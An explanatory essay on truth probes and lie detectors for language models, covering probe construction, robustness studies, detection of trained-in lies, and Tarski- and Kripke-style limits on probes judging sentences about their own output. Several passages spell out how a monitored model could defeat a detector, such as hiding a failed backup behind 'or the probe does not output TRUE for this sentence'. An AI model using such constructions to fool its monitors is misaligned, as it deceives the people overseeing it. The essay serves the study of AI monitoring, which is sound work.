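# How lie detectors for language models should handle statements about themselves and about the detector

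## Truth probes and the kinds of self-referential statement

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as the model processes a statement, and labels the statement true or false. Researchers build truth probes mostly hoping to catch lies. A model can write something false while its internal state still contains the correct answer, and a probe might reveal the mismatch. "Lie detector" is a broader term for any tool meant to detect when a model asserts something it believes is false. Some lie detectors include a truth probe, while others have a second model read the transcript or ask the suspected model follow-up questions.

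Most statements given to a probe are like "Paris is in France", but a few refer to themselves. "This sentence is not true", for example, leads to a contradiction whether we call it true or false. A sentence can cause similar trouble without the word "true" if it is about the label the probe will give it. The probe still returns a number for these sentences, so someone has to decide what that number should be.

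### From activations to a verdict

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it, based partly on earlier tokens. The numbers in the vector at a given token and layer are called activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B most closely, a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries. Most people look at the activations at a sentence's closing full stop, because the vector there has drawn on every earlier word.

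Asking the model outright would be simpler, but *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* gives the obvious reason for distrusting the reply: models make things up. The recipe for a probe that many later papers follow comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote lists of short, uncontroversial statements on a fixed template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", some true and some false. They ran each statement through models of the LLaMA-2 family and stored the activations over the final punctuation mark. Then they averaged. If μ₁ is the mean vector of the true statements and μ₀ the mean vector of the false ones, the "truth direction" is the difference between them:

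θ = μ₁ − μ₀

To read a new statement with activation x, one subtracts the overall mean μ of the training vectors, multiplies entry by entry with θ, adds up the products, and squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · (x − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe's verdict on a statement is TRUE if the statement's score is above a chosen threshold, usually 0.5, and FALSE if it is lower. Some designs also allow the verdicts NEITHER or BOTH.

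Suppose the vectors had two entries instead of 4,096. Two true statements have the vectors (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2). Two false ones have (0, 2) and (2, 4), with mean (1, 3). Subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives θ = (3, −1), and the overall mean is (2.5, 2.5). A new statement has the vector (3, 2). Subtracting the overall mean leaves (0.5, −0.5), and the product with θ is 3 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the verdict is TRUE. For a statement at (1, 2), the product would be −4 and the score about 0.02, so the verdict would be FALSE.

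Logistic regression is the common alternative. It uses the same formula for the score but finds the direction by adjusting the weights until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. Marks and Tegmark preferred the difference of means. If the training statements also vary in some other feature that overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the interference, and the tilted direction may no longer be the one the model uses. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate in their tests, but shifting activations along the difference-of-means direction did more to make the model treat false statements as true.

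This arithmetic does not check whether the input is a factual claim. A question, a line of verse or a row of typing errors also produces a vector, and therefore a score.

### How far to trust the score

Most of the results below use AUROC (or AUC), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe usually scores false statements above true ones.

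The 2023 evidence is now dated, but it explains why people took the idea seriously. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and their negations, then tested them on negated claims about Spanish vocabulary. Accuracy was 0.96 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.99 on the 70-billion-parameter one. Patterns of wording probably don't explain this, because in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) a classifier given only the words, without activations, scored 0.50 on the same transfer, no better than guessing. Other transfers went worse. Probes trained on "x is larger than y" scored 0.07 on "x is smaller than y" in the smaller model, getting nearly every statement backwards, and 0.55 in the larger.

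*Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single direction once on Qwen3-32B, froze it, and used it to rank 200 held-out statements in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. The AUC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, which is impressive for such a simple method, but at a threshold strict enough to hold false positives to 1%, the median true-positive rate was only 0.50.

A truth probe's performance depends on the layer it reads, the task and the wording of the prompt. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of that form, but on negated versions the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. They had apparently learned something closer to "this city goes with this country" than to truth. This problem disappeared only in the middle layers. A probe trained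 on counting claims about two cities dropped to 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the learned direction almost perpendicular to the one learned without it.

The evidence on rewording is mixed. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took true and false statements that probes could separate with an AUC of at least 0.96, then added typos, scrambled the word order, negated the statements or translated them. Separability fell as the text grew less like ordinary training text. They trained fresh probes on the altered statements, so the drop came from the model's representations and not merely from old probes failing on new input. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of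 medical questions, found a milder effect. The truth direction stayed largely intact when the register changed, but failed under negation and on a different collection of questions. Perhaps a change of register leaves the text closer to ordinary training text than scrambling the word order does.

Surrounding text can also change a probe's score. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that adding irrelevant sentences before a claim often changed the probe's output, even though such sentences should not affect whether the claim is true. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* that probes generalized well between short conversations ending on a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

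A probe with excellent test results may be measuring something other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. A standard truth probe trained on plain statements scored 0.07 because it ranked answers by whether they obeyed the instruction. When the researchers added training examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer, the new probe scored 1.000 on that test and 0.976 on a harder one with role-played conspiracy theorists and medieval physicians. Extra training data can therefore fix this kind of confusion, at least where someone has thought of it, but von Klinski and colleagues expect there are more.

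*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows most clearly how a probe comes to be so wrong. It describes a game in which a model had to tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. In the ally's conversations, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either. Such a probe scored 0.006 on the rival's conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, though it also had about twice as many training examples. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern on a larger scale. Probes generalized well across definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, but scored only about 0.55 on cases where a model gave up its own answer to please the user. Training on all the domains together restored performance.

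Lies that come from training are even harder to detect than lies that come from a prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it. One model believes the user is a woman and uses feminine endings when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The measure here is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Random guessing would score 0.5.

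| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of yes/no probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Training doesn't seem to account for all of this. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the gender behaviour instead, the "did you lie?" probe went back up to 0.85, but the other two detectors stayed poor. Those two seem to be bad at detecting this style of lie whether it is trained in or prompted. A judge that read the model's written reasoning still reached 0.82 on the trained-in lies, partly because the team had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

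A contest in July 2026 produced similar evidence. According to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account by one of the 19 competing teams, the organisers' baseline probes had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.71 on the harder of two datasets. All five linear probes the team tried were significantly inverted on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Its best method, which relied mainly on a smaller model to check the factual claims in the transcript, averaged 0.926 without access to activations.

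A truth probe is good at sorting plain factual statements that resemble its training examples, but its score on anything else is weak evidence. Self-referential sentences differ greatly from those examples. They contain no fact to recall, and many include a negation. A current probe's score on the liar sentence therefore cannot establish the right answer.

### Sorting the self-referential statements

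Self-reference by itself is harmless. "This sentence has five words" is true, as counting the words confirms. Logicians call such a sentence grounded because one can trace its truth value back to facts that do not involve the word "true". Sentences that use that word can also be grounded. For example, "'Snow is white' is true" depends on "Snow is white", which depends on the color of snow. The term comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined starting with no sentence marked true or false, marking those that the facts decide, then the sentences about them, and so on until another round changes nothing. The end state is called the minimal fixed point. Kripke counted a sentence as grounded if it is marked true or false there, according to Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues in *Notes to Liar Paradox*.

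The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", leads to a contradiction. If it is true, things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, things are as it describes, so it is true. The *Liar Paradox* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins with a variant that has "false" in place of "not true". The two wordings are equivalent if every sentence is either true or false, but not if a sentence can be something else.

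The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", has the opposite problem. It can be called either true or false without contradiction, and nothing determines which it is.

Sentences can also refer to themselves indirectly, through other sentences. "The next sentence is true" followed by "The previous sentence is false" creates the same kind of paradox as the liar, though each sentence would be unproblematic next to an ordinary one. In a closed ring of sentences, where each describes the next as true or false, there is a paradox if "false" occurs an odd number of times. With an even number, there are two consistent ways to assign the truth values, as with the truth-teller.

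Sometimes a statement is paradoxical even though nothing in its wording shows it. In an example of Kripke's, Smith's only remark about Jones is that most of what Jones says about Smith is false. Jones has made three claims: that Smith is a big spender, that Smith is soft on crime, and that everything Smith says about Jones is true. If Smith is a big spender and hard on crime, one of Jones's first two claims is true and the other is false, so the third decides the majority. The truth of each man's remark then depends on the other's, and neither can consistently be true or false. If Smith were a miser who was hard on crime, his remark would be true, because Jones's first two claims would both be false. A filter that looks for phrases like "this sentence" would miss the paradoxical case.

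Probe-referring statements are about what the probe outputs. Many are uninteresting, such as "The probe outputs TRUE for 'Paris is in France'", which we can check by running the probe on "Paris is in France". The interesting ones are about the probe's output for the statement itself. Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* proposes the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE" and tests sentences of this kind on a toy probe for the small model Qwen3.5-4B. The probe was trained on 120 sentences and was 94% accurate on 36 others. It scored "This sentence is written in English" correctly, but its results on sentences about its own score were erratic. A probe this small provides little more than an illustration, but the comparison suggests that self-reference alone did not cause the erratic scores.

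The liar's truth value depends on nothing outside the sentence, but these sentences are about a probe's output. Once the probe has run with a given model, layer and threshold, its output is a fact, so a statement about that output can be true or false. The difficulty is that the probe's verdict on the statement helps determine whether the statement is true.

### Six test statements

Any proposal for handling such sentences should be tested on the same examples. The table shows what happens to each example when the only verdicts are TRUE and FALSE.

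| Statement | Kind | Result with two verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is in English." | Grounded | TRUE is right |
| "This sentence is not true." | Liar | Each verdict leads to a contradiction |
| "This sentence is true." | Truth-teller | Each verdict is consistent, and nothing favours one |
| "The probe does not output TRUE for this sentence." | Probe-defeating | Each verdict is wrong |
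| "The probe outputs TRUE for this sentence." | Probe-fulfilling | Each verdict is right |
| "The city of Tarvosk is in Poland." | Claim about an invented city | FALSE, or perhaps no truth value |

Whichever verdict the probe gives on the probe-defeating statement is wrong. If the probe outputs TRUE, the statement is false. If it outputs FALSE, the statement is true, because the probe has not output TRUE. For the probe-fulfilling statement, either verdict is correct, because outputting TRUE makes the statement true and outputting FALSE makes it false.

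The wording "does not output TRUE" is deliberate, because it makes a harder test than Jansma's "evaluates to FALSE". The two are equivalent if the probe has only two verdicts. But if the probe can also output NEITHER, and does so for each sentence, Jansma's sentence is harmlessly false, while "The probe does not output TRUE for this sentence" is true.

The English sentence and the invented city serve as controls. A design that gives no verdict on "This sentence is in English" wrongly treats a self-referential sentence as a paradox. The claim about Tarvosk, the invented city, involves no self-reference. Some people would call it false because Poland has no city of that name. Others would say it is neither true nor false because it is about nothing, and some researchers have trained probes with a third class for such statements.

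A statement falls in a gap if it is neither true nor false, and in a glut if it is both. A detector that abstains gives no verdict and so asserts nothing about the statement, whereas one that answers NEITHER asserts that the statement falls in a gap, and it can be wrong.

An ordinary probe has none of these options. Its formula gives every vector a score, its threshold turns every score into TRUE or FALSE, and a monitored model can write "The probe does not output TRUE for this sentence" in any reply. A designer could add verdicts, assign a separate meaning to scores near one half, or let the probe report that its answer keeps flipping or give no verdict. Each choice changes what the probe-referring statements are about, because they are about whatever the probe does. Since the probe must return something for every input, what should it return for these six statements?

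## Why a probe cannot be right about every statement on its own output

A probe that can only answer TRUE or FALSE has no right answer to at least one of these six statements. Jansma argues that any truth probe must be wrong about something, however good the model or the training data. The argument draws on a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, and its conclusion is correct for a probe that always gives a verdict. Jansma also calls the argument's central sentence a paradox. I think that is the wrong word, because anyone can look up the sentence's truth value once the probe has run.

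### Jansma's argument

Jansma asks what a truth probe should output for the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the sentence is true, the probe outputs FALSE, so it has labelled a true sentence false. If the sentence is false, the probe's output is not FALSE, so it must be TRUE, and the probe has labelled a false sentence true.

From this, Jansma draws the general conclusion that no definable probe can exactly capture truth for a language rich enough to describe that probe and its outputs. Almost any probe is definable, because anyone who has trained a classifier can specify it exactly. English is rich enough, since the language only needs to be able to name the model and the probe and form sentences about what they do.

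The argument does not depend on how the probe works. Jansma points out that t could be a projection onto a direction or a non-linear classifier. The argument also applies to a person. A teacher who has to mark every card in a pile true or false will get one wrong if it reads "The teacher will not mark this card true." If she marks it true, it is false, and if she marks it false, it is true. This doesn't show that her brain has no representation of truth. Jansma's title, *Truth is not a direction*, is therefore a stronger claim than the argument supports. The argument would still hold if a model had a perfect truth direction for every statement that isn't about the probe.

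### What Tarski proved

Tarski proposed a test, Convention T, for definitions of "true" for a given language. The definition must imply every sentence of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains that he separated the language under discussion (the object language) from the language in which the definition is given (the metalanguage). If the two are the same, the definition also has to cover the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which leads to a contradiction.

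His theorem is about arithmetic, a language for adding and multiplying whole numbers. Arithmetic has no words for "sentence" or "this sentence", so it isn't obvious how to write a liar sentence in it. Kurt Gödel had found a way around this by giving every sentence and phrase a code number, which turns a claim about sentences into a claim about numbers.

Logicians can make a sentence refer to itself by diagonalization, which means filling the blank in a phrase with the phrase's own code number. If the phrase "___ is even" has code number 52, diagonalizing it gives "52 is even". (In a table with phrases down the side and code numbers along the top, sentences made this way lie on the diagonal.) Now suppose the phrase "The result of diagonalizing phrase ___ is not true" has code number 90. Diagonalizing it gives "The result of diagonalizing phrase 90 is not true." That sentence is itself the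 result of diagonalizing phrase 90, so it is about itself, although it contains only a number and a description of a procedure. The same procedure works if "not true" is replaced with any property that arithmetic can express.

With that in hand, *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (2020) proves the theorem in two lines. Write ⌜θ⌝ for the code number of a sentence θ, and suppose that some formula Γ holds of exactly the code numbers of true sentences. Then, for every sentence θ,

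Γ(⌜θ⌝) ↔ θ

Diagonalization gives a sentence λ that is true exactly when Γ does not hold of its code number:

λ ↔ ¬Γ(⌜λ⌝)

Substituting λ for θ in the first line gives Γ(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬Γ(⌜λ⌝), a contradiction. So no such formula Γ exists, and truth in arithmetic cannot be defined within arithmetic.

The contradiction disappears once we drop the supposition. Let Γ be any formula proposed as a definition of truth. Diagonalization still produces λ, which is false if Γ holds of its code number and true if Γ doesn't. Either way, λ is an ordinary sentence about numbers with an ordinary truth value, and Γ is wrong about it. The theorem therefore gives a method for finding a mistake in any proposed definition of truth.

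An arithmetical λ exists for a trained probe, but it would almost certainly be far too long for the model to read. The probe is a finite calculation, so some arithmetical formula holds of exactly the sentences it labels TRUE. To use that formula, λ would have to spell out the model's billions of weights. Only finitely many sentences are short enough for the model to read, and Tarski defined truth for a finite language by listing its true sentences. A huge lookup table could therefore, in principle, be right about every arithmetical sentence that fits into the model's input. A real probe cannot be right about every English sentence that fits, because a short English sentence can refer to it as "the probe" without spelling out the weights.

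*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies Tarski's theorem to the model instead of a probe. It concludes that a system reasoning in the language of arithmetic cannot define a complete truth predicate for its own arithmetical sentences. It isn't clear that a language model reasons in anything like that language. Jansma's argument doesn't depend on that assumption, because the probe is outside the model and the sentence is in plain English.

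Tarski concluded that defining truth for a language requires a stronger language. Partial definitions are still possible. Set theory cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but Azriel Levy showed that it can define truth separately for each class in an infinite series of classes of sentences. Every sentence of set theory is equivalent to one in some such class. Similarly, Tarski's theorem does not rule out a probe that is right about every statement on cities or medicine.

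### An error, not a paradox

The probe-defeating statement, D, is "The probe does not output TRUE for this sentence." Either verdict the probe gives on D is wrong, but a person can still determine whether D is true. If the log shows that the probe output FALSE, a colleague who reads it can say with complete confidence that D is true.

D is already true or false before the probe runs, because the weights, the text and the threshold fix the probe's output. In this respect it is like a claim about the millionth digit of π that nobody has yet checked.

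To get a contradiction out of D we need two premises:

1. D is true if and only if the probe does not output TRUE for D.
2. The probe outputs TRUE for D if and only if D is true.

Premise 1 follows from what D means. Premise 2 is the assumption that the probe is right about D. They cannot both be true, so premise 2 is false. Jansma introduces premise 2 with the words "a correct probe", and the argument refutes it.

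The liar sentence, L, needs only one premise:

L is true if and only if L is not true.

This follows from what L means, together with the principle behind Convention T. No device is involved, so to avoid it we have to revise something about truth, logic or language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) reports that no solution is generally accepted. Giving up premise 2 is easy by comparison, because nobody thought the probe was infallible.

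If "true" meant "labelled TRUE by the probe", premise 2 would hold by definition and D would mean the same as the liar sentence. As long as truth and the probe's output are different things, D is either true or false, and we need no theory of paradox to say which. An extra verdict such as NEITHER does not make the probe right about D, because D is true if the probe labels it NEITHER.

### Four kinds of statement about the probe's output

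D belongs to a family of statements about the probe's output, which can be TRUE, FALSE or "abstain". The family has one statement for each set S of these outputs: "The probe's output for this sentence is in S." The statement is true if the output is in S and false otherwise.

If the probe outputs TRUE, it is right exactly when the statement is true, which means TRUE is in S. If it outputs FALSE, it is right exactly when the statement is false, which means FALSE is not in S. These two conditions are independent, so there are four cases. The probe has three possible outputs, so there are eight possible sets S, two for each case.

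| S | Example in English | Right verdicts | If the probe abstains, the statement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, FALSE | "The probe gives a verdict on this sentence." | Only TRUE | false |
| TRUE, FALSE, abstain | "The probe gives a verdict on this sentence or abstains." | Only TRUE | true |
| abstain | "The probe abstains on this sentence." | Only FALSE | true |
| (empty) | "The probe both abstains and gives a verdict on this sentence." | Only FALSE | false |
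| TRUE | "The probe outputs TRUE for this sentence." | Either | false |
| TRUE, abstain | "The probe does not output FALSE for this sentence." | Either | true |
| FALSE | "The probe outputs FALSE for this sentence." | Neither | false |
| FALSE, abstain | "The probe does not output TRUE for this sentence." | Neither | true |

Half of the sentences in the table cause no problem. The probe can correctly output TRUE for "The probe gives a verdict on this sentence", even though the sentence refers to both itself and the probe. It can also correctly output FALSE for "The probe abstains on this sentence", because outputting FALSE means it has not abstained. A designer who excluded every sentence that mentions the probe would needlessly exclude these.

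Whether S includes "abstain" affects only the statement's truth value when the probe abstains, not which verdicts are right. Jansma's sentence is in the row for FALSE alone, and D is in the last row. If the probe abstains on both, Jansma's sentence is false and D is true, but the probe has made no mistake about either because it has asserted nothing.

The last two rows show that **no probe can give a verdict on every statement and always be right**. A probe can avoid being wrong about D only by abstaining. An ordinary probe cannot abstain, so it is wrong about D.

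More training data won't help. Von Klinski and colleagues found a probe that confused truth with obedience to instructions, and they largely fixed it by adding suitable examples. But D, unlike every other training statement, has a correct label that changes as the probe learns. If we label D TRUE and train until the probe agrees, D becomes false. If we label it FALSE and train until the probe agrees, D becomes true.

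Memorizing D as an exception won't help either, because D has endless variants. "Seven is a prime number, and the probe does not output TRUE for this sentence" causes the same problem. But if "seven" is changed to "eight", the sentence is false whatever the probe outputs, so FALSE is right. Telling the two sentences apart requires some knowledge of arithmetic as well as recognizing their form.

### Halting programs, unprovable truths and Laplace's demon

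Jansma compares the argument with Alan Turing's halting problem, in which a program called HALT is supposed to report whether any given program will eventually stop. We can write a program that runs HALT on its own code, then loops forever if HALT reports that it stops, and stops if HALT reports that it loops. This is an ordinary program that either stops or doesn't, so HALT must either be wrong about it or never answer. Here too, the contradiction appears only if we assume that HALT is always right.

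Another checker could be right about that program, but there would be a different program it could not be right about, so no single checker is right about every program. Likewise, a second probe can be right about D, since D concerns only the first probe's output. But the second probe cannot be right about the sentence "The second probe does not output TRUE for this sentence."

Gödel's theorem is a closer match for a probe that can abstain. Gödel constructed a sentence G of arithmetic that is true if and only if a given formal system does not prove G. If the system proves only truths, it can't prove G, because proving G would make G false. G is therefore true, so the system can't prove its negation either. If proving a sentence corresponds to answering TRUE, proving its negation to answering FALSE, and proving neither to abstaining, then G belongs in the last row of the table, next to D.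 The formal system avoids error by leaving G undecided, but an ordinary probe can't abstain.

Some sentences similar to D are real paradoxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "This sentence is not known by anyone." If the sentence were false, someone would know it, and it would have to be true because only truths can be known. So the sentence is true. But anyone who follows this proof then knows the sentence, which makes it false. If we replace "known" with "labelled TRUE", the argument works only if the classifier never labels a false sentence TRUE, and the classifier may not be that reliable.

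A much more powerful probe would not escape this problem. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that limits apply to any device that predicts, observes or otherwise infers facts about a universe containing it, whatever the laws of physics are. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) illustrates one such limit with Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from complete knowledge of the present. In effect, we ask Laplace in the morning whether, at noon, he will be thinking something other than "yes". If he is thinking "yes" at noon, that answer is wrong, because the right answer was "no". If he is thinking "no", that is also wrong, because the right answer was "yes". The result holds however well he calculates, even in a finite universe and for devices more powerful than any computer.

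I find this comparison the most helpful because the question is so easy that anyone standing next to Laplace could answer it at noon. Laplace fails because his answer is part of what the question is about, and the probe fails on D for the same reason. A better model, a deeper layer or a better classifier would not change that.

### Does "the probe" refer to anything?

One could object that "the probe" in a prompt may not refer to any particular probe. Researchers can train thousands of probes on one model, using different layers, data and thresholds, so it is unclear which one D is about. If it is about none of them, D resembles the claim about the invented city of Tarvosk, and perhaps FALSE is the right verdict after all.

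This objection is fair for a sentence typed into a model that nobody is monitoring, but then there is also no probe output to be right or wrong. When an operator does run a probe, a writer can identify that specific probe by description, such as "the classifier that decides whether the operator flags this reply". If the operator combines several probes into one decision, the sentence can refer to the combined decision. The description also has to pick out the right occurrence of the sentence, because the surrounding text can change a probe's output, as Schouten and colleagues found. "The output for this sentence, here, in this reply" does this. The impossibility result needs only one sentence that successfully refers to its own probe output, so it holds even if other sentences fail to do so.

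The word "this" might also look suspicious. Philosophers have sometimes blamed the liar paradox on it, but W. V. O. Quine found a way to do without it, which we can adapt to the probe:

"Does not get TRUE from the probe when preceded by its own quotation" does not get TRUE from the probe when preceded by its own quotation.

Putting the quoted phrase after its own quotation produces the whole sentence. The sentence therefore means that the probe does not output TRUE for the sentence itself. This is diagonalization again, with quotation marks in place of code numbers.

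Self-reference by description can also depend on facts about the world. Heck's *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* mentions Tarski's "empirical" liars, such as a sentence about the only sentence in bold italics on a certain page, when it is itself that sentence. A monitored model could end a reply with "The last sentence of reply 4117 does not get TRUE from the probe." The probe cannot be right about this statement if it ends reply 4117, but the same wording at the end of reply 4118 is about a different sentence and may be easy to check.

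Heck cautions that the sentence the usual proof constructs in arithmetic refers to itself only by description, not by name, and that this sometimes matters. For example, if we try to construct a sentence about its own right-hand side, the standard method gives us one that has no right-hand side. But D only needs to be true exactly when the probe does not output TRUE for it, and a description is enough for that.

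A model may not know anything about its own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models, so the experiments don't show that the models had any special access to their internal states. A model might therefore have trouble predicting the probe's verdict by introspection. But it doesn't need to predict the verdict to write D, because either verdict on D would be wrong.

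### Are such sentences too rare to matter?

Statements about a probe's own output matter little for its accuracy on ordinary text. The argument proves that at least one error exists, but doesn't establish how often errors occur. Current probes have much more pressing problems with statements that don't involve self-reference. Jansma's toy probe, for example, mislabelled "five times seven is thirty-five". A probe that failed only on statements about its own output would be a major improvement on current ones. Jansma accepts that probes can be very useful for spotting misaligned behaviour early, and observes that undecidability has not seriously hindered mathematics.

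Rarity is less comforting when the writer of the text has a reason to defeat the detector, since a monitored model can produce a rare sentence whenever it likes. D on its own gains it little, because a wrong verdict on D misleads us only about D. But a model could attach a claim that we do care about:

"Either the backup ran last night, or the probe does not output TRUE for this sentence."

If the backup ran, the sentence is true and TRUE is the right verdict. If it didn't run, only the second half can make the sentence true, so the sentence behaves exactly like D. The probe therefore has no right verdict when the model is hiding a failed backup. Testing "The backup ran last night" separately solves this, because that claim isn't about the probe. An operator can do this by hand for one suspicious sentence, but an automatic detector must first identify that the sentence needs to be split.

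## The case for answering "neither true nor false", or "both"

The liar fits neither among the true sentences nor among the false ones, so a designer could add a third verdict, either NEITHER for sentences in a gap or BOTH for sentences in a glut. The difficulty is applying the new verdict to the liar without also applying it to "This sentence is in English" or to every remark that contains the word "true". Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, gave an exact procedure for deciding which sentences fall in the gap. Others had already proposed gaps, but Kripke complained that their proposals were "mere suggestions, not genuine theories". *Kripke on Truth* ranks his paper as the most influential publication on truth and paradox since Tarski's of 1935.

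### Kripke's construction

Someone who knows all of English except the word "true" could learn it by following two rules. They call a sentence true exactly when they would assert the sentence itself, and they deny that it is true exactly when they would deny the sentence. At first they can apply these rules only to sentences that don't contain "true", such as "Snow is white". But once they have asserted "'Snow is white' is true", they can call that sentence true as well, and so on.

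To turn this story into a procedure, we need rules for compound sentences in which some part has no value yet. Kripke mainly used the "strong Kleene" rules, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. In the table, a dash means "no value yet", and swapping A and B doesn't change the last two columns.

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
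| true | – | false | – | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |
| false | – | true | false | – |
| – | – | – | – | – |

A compound gets a value only if every way of filling in the dashes would give the same result. If A is true, "A or B" is true whatever B turns out to be, but "A and B" has no value until B has one. The same rule applies to general claims. "Every sentence on this page is true" becomes false as soon as one sentence is false, and becomes true only when all of them are true.

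The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with no sentence marked true or false.
2. Evaluate every sentence by the rules. "X is true" has whatever value X's mark gives it, and no value if X has no mark.
3. Replace the old marks with the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round changes nothing.

Here are five sentences to try it on:

1. Paris is in France.
2. Sentence 1 is true.
3. Sentence 2 is true, or sentence 4 is true.
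4. Sentence 4 is not true.
5. Sentence 5 is true.

Sentence 4 is the liar and sentence 5 is the truth-teller. Each round uses only the marks from the round before.

| Sentence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | – | true | true | true |
| 3 | – | – | true | true |
| 4 (liar) | – | – | – | – |
| 5 (truth-teller) | – | – | – | – |

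Sentence 3 is marked true even though it mentions the liar, because its first half is enough to make it true. Round 4 changes nothing, so the marks have reached a fixed point. There, "X is true" and X always have the same status, which is what we wanted from the word "true".

The procedure works because each round can add marks but cannot remove or reverse any, a property logicians call monotonicity. This holds because the Kleene rules give a value only where no later information could overturn it. The procedure also needs the dashes. A teaching handout, *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, explains that if "true" must either apply or fail to apply to every sentence, the liar prevents us from choosing a set of "true" sentences that matches the sentences this choice makes true.

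Kripke insisted that "undefined" is not a third truth value. "Undefined", marked with a dash, means only that the procedure has not assigned the sentence a truth value. This distinction will matter when a probe has to output something in place of the dash.

### More than one fixed point

Starting with no marks leads to the least fixed point, meaning that every other fixed point contains all of its marks. If we instead start with the truth-teller, sentence 5 ("Sentence 5 is true"), marked true, it evaluates to true and keeps its mark. If we start with it marked false, it evaluates to false and again keeps its mark. The truth-teller can therefore be true or false, depending on where we start.

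The liar, sentence 4, cannot consistently be marked true or false. If we mark it true, evaluating it gives false, and if we mark it false, evaluating it gives true. Kripke called a sentence paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point. The liar and the truth-teller are both ungrounded, but only the liar is paradoxical.

Another of Kripke's examples is "Either this sentence or its negation is true." It has no value in the least fixed point. If we mark it true, its first half makes it true again. If we mark it false, its negation is true, so its second half makes it true and it cannot stay false. Some fixed points make it true and none makes it false, so TRUE would not be an arbitrary answer. Kripke showed that there is a largest fixed point among those whose values never conflict with any other fixed point's. A probe based on that fixed point would answer TRUE here and still answer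 NEITHER for the truth-teller. Kripke thought the least fixed point was probably the most natural model of our ordinary concept of truth, but declined to recommend any fixed point over the others.

Ten separate truth-tellers can each be true, false or unmarked, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 fixed points. Cain and Damnjanovic (1991), in *On the Weak Kleene Scheme in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, point out that a language with arithmetic and a truth predicate has infinitely many truth-tellers, and as many fixed points as there are real numbers. A probe that answered TRUE for some truth-tellers and FALSE for others could be consistent, but nothing would justify treating them differently.

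We also have to choose the evaluation rules. Under the "weak Kleene" rules, a compound sentence has no truth value if any part of it has none. Cain and Damnjanovic showed that the number of fixed points then depends on which code numbers we give the sentences, which seems a poor basis for a theory of truth. A dishonest model could also exploit these rules by adding "or the liar is true" to any claim, which would remove the claim's truth value. Under the strong Kleene rules, a true claim with that ending stays true, but a false one still loses its truth value.

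### A paradox that depends on geography

Suppose a monitored model gives this answer:

"Riga is in Latvia. Riga is in Estonia. Most sentences in this answer are false."

The first sentence is true and the second is false, so whether most of the sentences are false depends on the third. If the third is true, only one of the three is false, which makes the third false. If it is false, two of the three are false, which makes it true. The third sentence is therefore paradoxical, although it contains no unusual phrase and would cause no paradox in most answers.

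Whether it is paradoxical depends on the map.

| Situation | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence |
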